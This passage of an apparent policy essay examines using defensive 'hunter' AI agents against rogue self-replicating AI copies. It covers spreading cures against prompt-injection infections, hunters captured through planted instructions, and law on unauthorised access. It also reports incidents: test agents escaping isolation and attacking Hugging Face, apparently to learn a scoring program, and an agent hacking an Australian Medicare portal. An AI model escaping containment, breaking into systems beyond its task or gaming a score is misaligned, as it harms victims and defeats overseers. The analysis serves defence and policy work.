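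The "tax" in the title of Peigné and colleagues' paper is the loss of cooperation. The researchers also sent agents harmless but odd requests and measured how often they complied, because a defence that makes agents refuse everything unusual would be useless. They concluded that the defences tended to reduce cooperation. Yet *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports from the same experiment that agents accepted 87.1% of the odd requests without any defence, 87.5% with the passive vaccine and 87.6% with the active one. On average, then, the vaccines did not reduce cooperation. The loss must have come mainly from the safety instructions or from particular models, which would fit the researchers' remark that they saw the trade-off for some models only.

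Defenders of a large open network can't vaccinate every agent in advance, as the owner of the laboratory could, because other people own most of the agents. *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a cure for that situation, which spreads from the few agents a defender controls to the rest.

Their agents discuss images. Each keeps an album, picks an image that fits the conversation and sends it to a partner, which stores it. An attacker can turn an image into a virus by altering it so that agents nearly always pick it and then produce malicious output. Every agent that receives the virus becomes a carrier. When a defending agent receives it, a language model that checks the agent's output detects the malicious content. The agent then makes a cure, a new image that agents are slightly more likely to pick than the virus but that leads to normal output. Infected agents that receive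 the cure tend to pick it over the virus and pass it on.

To describe the infection, Wu and colleagues start from an equation in an earlier study. In each round, half of the agents send an image and the other half receive one. If r is the infected share, β the chance that an infected sender infects its partner, and γ the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round, then

dr/dt = β·r·(1 − r)/2 − γ·r

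The infection dies out if β is less than 2γ. Otherwise, the infected share of agents settles at 1 − 2γ/β. For example, it settles at 75% if β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1.

The cure also replicates, so it competes with the infection. Let ε be the chance that a cured sender cures an infected partner, and η the chance that an infected sender reinfects a cured one. Wu and colleagues prove that the infection disappears in the long run if ε is greater than η. The same rule applies to two worms that can evict each other. The one that is slightly better at evicting the other eventually takes every machine, however late it starts.

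The cure can take a long time to spread, though. Once nearly every agent has one image or the other, the ratio of infected to cured agents falls at a relative rate of (ε − η)/2 per round. Suppose that 99% are infected and 1% cured. If ε is 0.9 and η is 0.1, the proportions reverse in about 23 rounds. If ε is 0.6 and η is 0.4, they take about 92. Wu and colleagues report that the cure worked in their 64-round simulations and withstood attackers who adapted to it.

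The proof assumes that agents never lose the cure. In the simulations, each agent kept only ten images, and an agent that dropped the cure from its album could catch the virus again. All the agents used the same model, Llava-1.5-7B. Wu and colleagues chose this partly to save computing power and note that it makes the system easier to infect. Sharing a model probably also makes the system easier to cure, since a cure that works on one agent should work on all of them.

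Cowpox resembles a counter-worm because its cure enters other people's agents without their owners' consent, exploiting how the agents choose images just as the virus does. It causes much less trouble than Welchia because it travels in messages the agents would have sent anyway. However, if the checking model wrongly flags a harmless image, the defending agent would make a "cure" for that too, and a flawed cure would spread through the whole group.

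*Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026), which proposes a rival method, objects that cures of this sort make agents' answers more alike and suppress the infection without really restoring the infected agents. The objection seems fair, because an agent that still has the virus in its album and merely prefers the cure is like a device with Hajime on it, protected only as long as the protector is there.

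Vaccines can also wear off. *Agent-Native Immune System* (2026) includes this in its model of how infections spread among agents, and explains that a vaccine may stop working when someone retrains the underlying model or the attack changes. In the example with β at 0.8 and γ at 0.1, defenders would have to keep more than 75% of the agents immune to stop an infection from spreading. If immunity lasts ten days on average, they must reach each unprotected agent again within an average of about three and a third days. A company could do this for its own agents, but it is hard to imagine anyone doing it for agents that belong to others.

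These experiments show that a well-chosen message can protect or restore an agent that somebody has misled, and that this protection can spread. None of them involved agents that had copied themselves onto stolen servers. A rogue copy that pursues its own aims, or somebody else's, has no reason to accept such a message.

### When the defender hits the wrong machines

Going by the false-alarm arithmetic, a hunter would probably remove more legitimate agents than rogue ones early in an outbreak. Defensive software can also do great harm without choosing a wrong target. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers a file that told its software what kinds of behaviour to treat as hostile. The new rules referred to 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. It crashed when it tried to read the twenty-first, and because it ran in the most privileged part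 of the operating system, Windows crashed too.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had disabled about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's estimate, including computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. Many crashed every time they started, so people had to repair them one at a time, often by hand. The insurance company Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

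The change was fully authorised. Customers had installed and paid for the software, and the company was competent and could withdraw the file at once. Some customers had set the program to stay one version behind, but that setting did not apply to detection-rule files. A network of hunter agents would need a similar channel to teach all of them quickly to recognise a new kind of rogue copy, and one bad description could then reach all of them.

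The usual remedy is to send a change to a few machines first. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of its customers' machines and waited an hour, it would have crashed roughly 85,000 instead of 8.5 million. The harm from waiting depends on how fast the rogue software spreads. At Blaster's early speed, the number of infected machines would have grown about 100-fold in an hour. AI copies that need 30 to 60 minutes to make another copy, as in Air and colleagues' tests, would multiply two- to fourfold in that time if every copy made new ones without pause. Defenders therefore have time to test changes against such copies, at least for now, but would not have had time against Blaster.

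### When the quarry captures the hunter

To decide whether an agent is rogue, a hunter that uses a language model may have to read the agent's files, logs and messages. A rogue agent can write instructions into any of these, and the hunter might follow them, which is a weakness that older security software lacked. Palisade Research used the same technique against attackers by hiding instructions in its decoy servers.

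Peigné and colleagues' results give some idea of how often this might work, though they measured a group of agents rather than a single hunter. Even with the best defence, one run in ten ended in an explosion. A hunter would face the risk of capture on every machine it visited. If that risk were only 1% per visit, a hunter that visited 100 machines would have a 63% chance of being captured at least once. A captured hunter would still have its pass and its ability to break into machines.

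Hunters that share information could spread the damage. *Agent-Native Immune System* warns that well-protected individual agents can still form a compromised group if peers distribute malicious vaccines or someone attacks the way the group communicates. Signing the vaccines would help, but a captured hunter might be able to sign them too. In a safer design, hunters could only report what they found, and a separate, well-guarded system would decide what to send back. This would be slower, and the separate system would become the obvious target.

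A hunter can reduce the risk by using checks that don't require a language model to interpret text the opponent wrote, such as comparing a file with known stolen weights or checking which addresses a server contacts. No instruction hidden in the file can change the result. But such checks miss a lot, and they would not have shown whether Alice's forgotten copy was rogue.

### Copies that drift

*Personality Self-Replicators* describes mutation that can be as simple as an agent adding a line to its own personality files. The copies that spread best then make up more of the next generation. A hunter that copied itself and edited its own files would change in the same way. If each copy had a 1% chance of having its instructions altered, only 37% of the hunters would still have the original instructions after a hundred generations. Selection would also favour hunters that copied themselves a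 little more readily than their orders required.

This kind of drift is avoidable. Computers copy files exactly, and the organisation that signs the passes could include a digital fingerprint of the hunter's files in each pass, so that any edit made the pass invalid. Hunters could then carry what they learned to the next machine only if the organisation approved the change. Digital vermin could not work under this rule, because Vermeer's design requires them to modify themselves. The fingerprint would not detect changes to a rented model, which the provider may update without touching the hunter's files.

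Drift among the rogue copies is harder to prevent, and the hunters may influence its direction by removing only the copies they can detect. Suppose ten of 1,000 copies happen to behave in a way that the hunter can't detect. A sweep removes the other 990. If the survivors double every week, there are more than a thousand copies again after seven weeks, and the same hunter can't find any of them. One commenter under the post compared this to antibiotic resistance and argued that defenders shouldn't attack a population of such agents unless they are reasonably sure of removing all of it.

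That advice goes too far, because the ten hidden copies would have multiplied anyway and removing the others doesn't make them harder to detect. The sweep helps them only if they had been competing with the others for something scarce, such as vulnerable GPU servers. The defenders have also prevented seven weeks of harm and gained time to work out what the survivors look like. The comparison is still a good reason to keep looking after an apparent success.

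### Agents that exceed their orders

The clearest warning that a hunter agent might disobey comes from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an environment meant to be isolated. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

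Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them. That was nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. These dates don't show whether any defensive agent helped detect or contain the attack, but an automated defence that worked as its advocates hope should have acted within hours.

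These agents were much more like a hunter force than like rogue AI copies. They ran for a developer that was entitled to run them, so they were not rogue in the usual sense. They were also numerous, skilled at breaking into computers and able to communicate, and they had a scored task. A developer would probably train hunters similarly, by rewarding them for each rogue copy they removed. Such training could reward a hunter for counting legitimate agents as rogue, leaving a few copies alive to find later, or interfering with whatever kept the score. Penalties for wrong removals would help only if somebody checked the removals.

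The delay in identifying the agents also matters for hunters. The victim could see that somebody had broken in, but the developer took another four days to connect the attack with its own test. If hunters attacked the wrong company, their operator would be best placed to recognise and stop them, provided it recorded where each hunter went and immediately checked any report of a break-in against that record.

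## Unauthorized access and escalation between states

If OpenAI's agents had entered Hugging Face's servers to delete a rogue AI copy, they would still have been breaking in. Liability under computer-crime laws depends on whether the person responsible had permission and, with few exceptions, not on their reason for entering.

The main American law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. Reading the information can be enough, so a hunter agent that reads files without authorization to decide whether a copy is rogue could commit the offence before it deleted anything. Sending code that intentionally damages a computer is a separate crime. The law defines damage as any impairment of the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. A counter-worm's author could argue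 that deleting Blaster impaired nothing the owner wanted, but Welchia also restarted people's computers and clogged their networks.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts authorized work by American police and intelligence agencies, but not work by private defenders. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people who test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith, if they work in a way designed to avoid harm. A counter-worm that spreads to strangers' machines would be very unlikely to qualify, and the policy doesn't stop the machines' owners from suing.

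Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 makes it a crime to use a computer to gain access to programs or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. A second offence covers unauthorized acts by someone who intends to impair a computer or is reckless about doing so. An author who sincerely believed his counter-worm was harmless might avoid conviction for the second offence but not the first.

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty with about 80 parties, requires its members to outlaw intentional access to computers "without right". Members may limit the offence to people with dishonest intent, so someone who releases a counter-worm with good intentions might have a defence in a country that chose this option. But members must also outlaw deleting or altering other people's data without right, which a program that removes rogue copies does. Russia and China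 have not joined.

Few people have been prosecuted under these laws for writing counter-worms. The closest to a test case is the prosecution of Max Butler, a Californian security consultant. In 1998 he wrote a program that broke into US military and other government computers through a flaw in their name-server software, then fixed the flaw but left a back door for him. He pleaded guilty and in 2001 was sentenced to 18 months in prison. Because of the back door, it is hard to tell from his case how a court would have treated someone who only patched the flaw.

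Nobody has publicly identified Welchia's author, and the developers of Wifatch and BrickerBot have stayed anonymous. Investigators caught Jeffrey Lee Parson, a Minnesota teenager who had released a variant of Blaster, and he was sentenced to 18 months in prison. The law seems mainly to have led counter-worm authors to hide their identities.

### Attempts to widen permission

Some companies want the right to pursue attackers into other people's computers, a practice known as hacking back. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which Representative Tom Graves introduced in 2017 and again in 2019, would have given them a defence against criminal charges if they entered an attacker's computer to identify the attacker, disrupt a continuing attack on their own network, or monitor the attacker. They would have had to notify the FBI first, and anyone they harmed could still have sued them. Neither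 version became law.

The bill would have done little against rogue AI copies. It allowed a victim to destroy only its own data on somebody else's computer. A developer whose model had been stolen might have argued that the weights were its data, but the bill also ruled out intrusive access to an intermediary's computer, meaning one that the attacker uses but does not own. Any server a rogue copy had broken into would probably count as an intermediary's computer.

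In August 2025, Representative David Schweikert proposed letting the president issue letters of marque against cybercriminals. Such letters once permitted private ships to attack a nation's enemies. Private hacking back still appears to be illegal in the United States.

Japan gave a similar power to the state instead. A law that its parliament passed in May 2025 lets the police and, in the gravest cases, the Self-Defense Forces enter and neutralise a server that attackers are using, even if it is abroad. An independent commission normally has to approve this beforehand, but the authorities may report to it afterwards if there is no time. The police must consult the foreign minister before acting on a server in another country. The law takes effect in stages, with full operation planned for 2027. Legislators had human hackers in mind, but the same rules could presumably cover a server running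 a rogue AI copy that attacked important systems.

### A defender that obeys the law

Some writers on AI safety think the law would handicap a defensive AI even if it reliably did what its owners wanted. Its owners would be people, companies or agencies liable for its actions, so they would have to keep it within the law, while a rogue AI would have no such limit. The defender LeCun expects to win might therefore be strong enough to stop its opponent but have no legal right to do so.

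How far such a defender could go depends on who runs it.

| Who runs the defender | Where it could act | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Its own and its clients' machines | Few rights on anyone else's |
| Police | Their own country | Must wait for a crime, and usually stop at the border |
| Army | Abroad, under the law of war | The other country may treat it as an act of war |
| Intelligence service | At home or abroad, in secret | Discovery may cause a crisis |

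The argument also allows for an AI that has taken over a government's functions. Such an AI would have the widest powers, but it is unclear whether voters would accept it.

A company that has lost control of its AI system can ask others to stop it. But an owner may not believe that the system is dangerous, or may want it to take power. In that case only the police could step in, and only once the system broke the law. If it gained power entirely by legal means, such as persuasion, they would have no grounds to act.

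Laws against unauthorised access get in the way of removal mainly when the machine's owner doesn't respond, or when the machine is in a country that won't help. If stolen weights are running on a university's server, the developer can't authorise anyone to enter it, but the university can delete them itself. Hosting companies and model providers can also cut off a customer under their contracts, without going to court. If a copy broke into its server, the break-in is already a crime, so the police don't have to wait.

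Governments can also change the law, though slowly. Japan announced its policy in December 2022, and its parliament passed the law in May 2025. The same writers warn that looser rules for defensive AIs could threaten people or make their lives worse, which is a good reason to grant specific powers instead of a general exemption.

### Warrants, advance consent and emergency powers

The Qakbot warrant covered a very large number of machines, and a warrant for hunter agents could do the same if it described its targets as precisely. If most of a detector's alarms were false, as in the earlier example, a warrant for every flagged machine would mostly expose innocent people to a search, and a judge should refuse it. A second, independent test would make the application much stronger. American judges can already approve warrants by telephone, but gathering the evidence would take longer, and the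 rogue copies could multiply in the meantime.

Owners could instead agree in advance. A hosting company's contract might let an accredited hunter inspect and suspend a server that shows certain signs. Customers who install security software already accept something like this. Such contracts would suit GPU servers best, because large companies rent out many of them. They would not help with machines whose owners never signed one. Customers who accepted a contract without reading it might also be surprised when a hunter deleted their agents.

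Emergency powers would cover the rest. Japan's rule that officials may act first and report afterwards is one model. A government could limit such a power to a few days and to particular kinds of machine, and have a court review every entry later. But for the power to be useful, officials would have to declare the emergency early, when most alarms are still false. Some legal systems also excuse a person who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm, but a private defender who relied on this would learn only at trial whether the court agreed.

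### The owner's claim

A defender's action may be illegal and still be right. Few people would blame a neighbour who broke into a burning house while the owner was away to stop the fire from spreading. An infected computer also endangers others, often without its owner's knowledge, and that danger weakens the owner's claim to be left alone.

But the neighbour can see the fire and has a fair idea of what his water will damage. A hunter's detector may be wrong, and a program entering remotely may be unable to determine whether the computer controls a website or a hospital pump. A counter-worm that also protects clean machines is like a neighbour entering houses that aren't on fire.

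The white worm that Bonacina and colleagues modelled first prompts owners to install an update, but once it activates, they can't do so themselves until it has finished. Japan has used a milder intrusion since 2019, but parliament still had to amend the law to permit it. A public research institute tries common passwords on household devices, and internet providers warn the owners of those it can log in to.

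Entering a machine without consent seems defensible when it is harming other people, the evidence concerns that particular machine, nobody can reach the owner in time, and the owner can undo the change. The FBI's repair of hijacked TP-Link routers in 2026 came close to meeting these conditions, while Welchia met hardly any of them. Even when entry is defensible, whoever entered should tell the owner afterwards and pay for any damage, since doing so does not slow the response.

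### How a removal could look like an attack

Removers have crossed borders without causing a crisis. Most of the machines infected with the Retadup worm were in Latin America, and the French police used a server in France to clean them. No government seems to have objected. But governments may have had less reason to object in this case, because the machines contacted the police server themselves, the malware belonged to ordinary criminals, and the police announced what they had done.

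Governments disagree about whether entering a foreign computer violates international law. In 2018 Britain's attorney general said that no specific rule prohibited it unless it amounted to coercive interference in another country's affairs. A year later, the French defence ministry said that a state's unauthorized entry into French systems could violate France's sovereignty. If Britain sent defensive agents onto French servers, it might consider this lawful while France did not.

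Hunters would look like hackers to the people defending those servers, because they would probe for weaknesses, break in and delete programs. Deleting the rogue copy would also destroy the best evidence that it had been there, so a careful operator would save a copy first. Mistakes would make the operator's explanation harder to believe. If a fifth of the machines in the detector example were abroad and the hunters acted on every alarm, they would enter about 2,200 foreign machines, of which about 2,000 would have no rogue copy.

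A government that found another state's hunter programs on its networks might delete them, cut off the networks they came from or attack the systems that control them. If the hunters classified its security software as hostile, both sides would be removing each other's programs. Officials might also reject an honest explanation, because a state that wanted to spy could claim to be hunting rogue AI.

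No known crisis of this kind has occurred, but RAND's exercises on the worldwide cyberattack show that a government's response could depend heavily on who officials think is responsible. Smith and colleagues gave each group two hours to play two rounds. In the first, an attack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. Participants said that an attack by China would be an act of war and would call for an assertive response to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, participants wanted China in an international coalition. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. They considered these responses incompatible. Uncertainty about further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive action.

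In the second round, set a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. In all four runs they wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic weapons. They also wanted rules of engagement for such an opponent and a private channel to China, set up before any crisis. They noted that some measures made sense whoever was responsible, including protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

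Attribution mattered partly because the exercise withheld the culprit's identity in the first round. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts and 17 were current or former American officials, so the exercises can't show how Chinese leaders would react. But if American hunters entered Chinese networks, officials in Beijing would, like the participants in the first round, have to work out who was responsible, and they might conclude that the United States had attacked them.

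### An OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

In June 2026 an AI agent entered a foreign government's system without permission. OpenAI was running an internal test and had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events using emails and messages that the Australian government released in November. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from a health institute's website. It then turned to a portal with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and found a way to run its own instructions on the server. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

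OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, during a review of past test and training runs. It did not tell the agency that runs the portal until 10 September, in an email to an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency noticed the email almost 36 hours later and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the intrusion on 19 September, three months after it happened. Meanwhile, the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

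The government announced the breach on 24 September. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called it relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and particularly criticized the delay. A task force would consider whether anyone had committed a crime and whether the law suited AI agents, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Australia treated the intrusion as a company's failure, and there is no sign that it suspected the US government. The two countries are allies, the damage was slight, and OpenAI had admitted what happened.

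At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents acted against their users' intentions. Kwon also said OpenAI would support mandatory breach reporting, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

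On 10 November Albanese accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, AI companies will have to report breaches and misbehaviour by their systems, and a new regulator will evaluate models and impose penalties. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that officials will consider a separate offence of failing to prevent harm, and that OpenAI is not expected to be penalised for the June breach.

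The proposed failure-to-prevent offence would fill a gap. Laws against hacking usually require somebody to have intended the access, and OpenAI says that it did not. The operator of a hunter agent would have no such excuse, because hunters are designed to get into other people's machines. Existing law is therefore harsher on someone who deliberately sends an agent to remove a rogue AI than on a company whose agent breaks in by accident. The new offence could also cover a hunter that exceeded its instructions, and the planned reporting duty would at least ensure that the machine's owner was told.

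### Channels between governments

The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that if a similar incident involved American and Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government could assure the other that the incident was not a deliberate attack. Some general channels exist, though none was designed for AI agents. Members of the Budapest Convention each keep a contact point open around the clock to help one another's investigators, and the United Nations set up a worldwide directory of government contacts for cyber incidents in 2024. The United States and Russia agreed in 2013 on a direct line for cyber crises.

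The United States and China have been trying to set up a channel for talks about AI since 2023. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a 2024 meeting in Switzerland at which the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. That November the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. Interest in talks revived in 2026 after Anthropic announced Mythos, whose hacking ability alarmed both governments.

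When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to establish what the White House called a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' statements, and the Chinese one says "AI" instead. The two countries also began a separate dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to share.

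In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology analyst Paul Triolo suggested that one likely reason to use the channel would be an autonomous agent getting into websites or other systems in either country without permission. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closed a hospital. The Medicare breach and a single hunter on a Chinese server would both fit Triolo's description, but probably neither would fit Chan's.

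In November, before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described a direct channel as a goal of the talks, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Neither government appears to have announced since then that the channel is working. Bessent did report an agreement that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. As he described it, the agreement might require a person to give the order if an army released hunters into foreign networks, but nobody would have to check each removal.

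A working channel would not have helped Australia in the summer of 2026, because OpenAI took until August to find the breach and until September to report it. A government that released hunters would know about them from the start and could tell the other side beforehand which addresses they would come from, how to verify their passes and when they would expire. But the other government could use the same information to block the hunters, either because it distrusted them or because it wanted to keep the AI system they were looking for.
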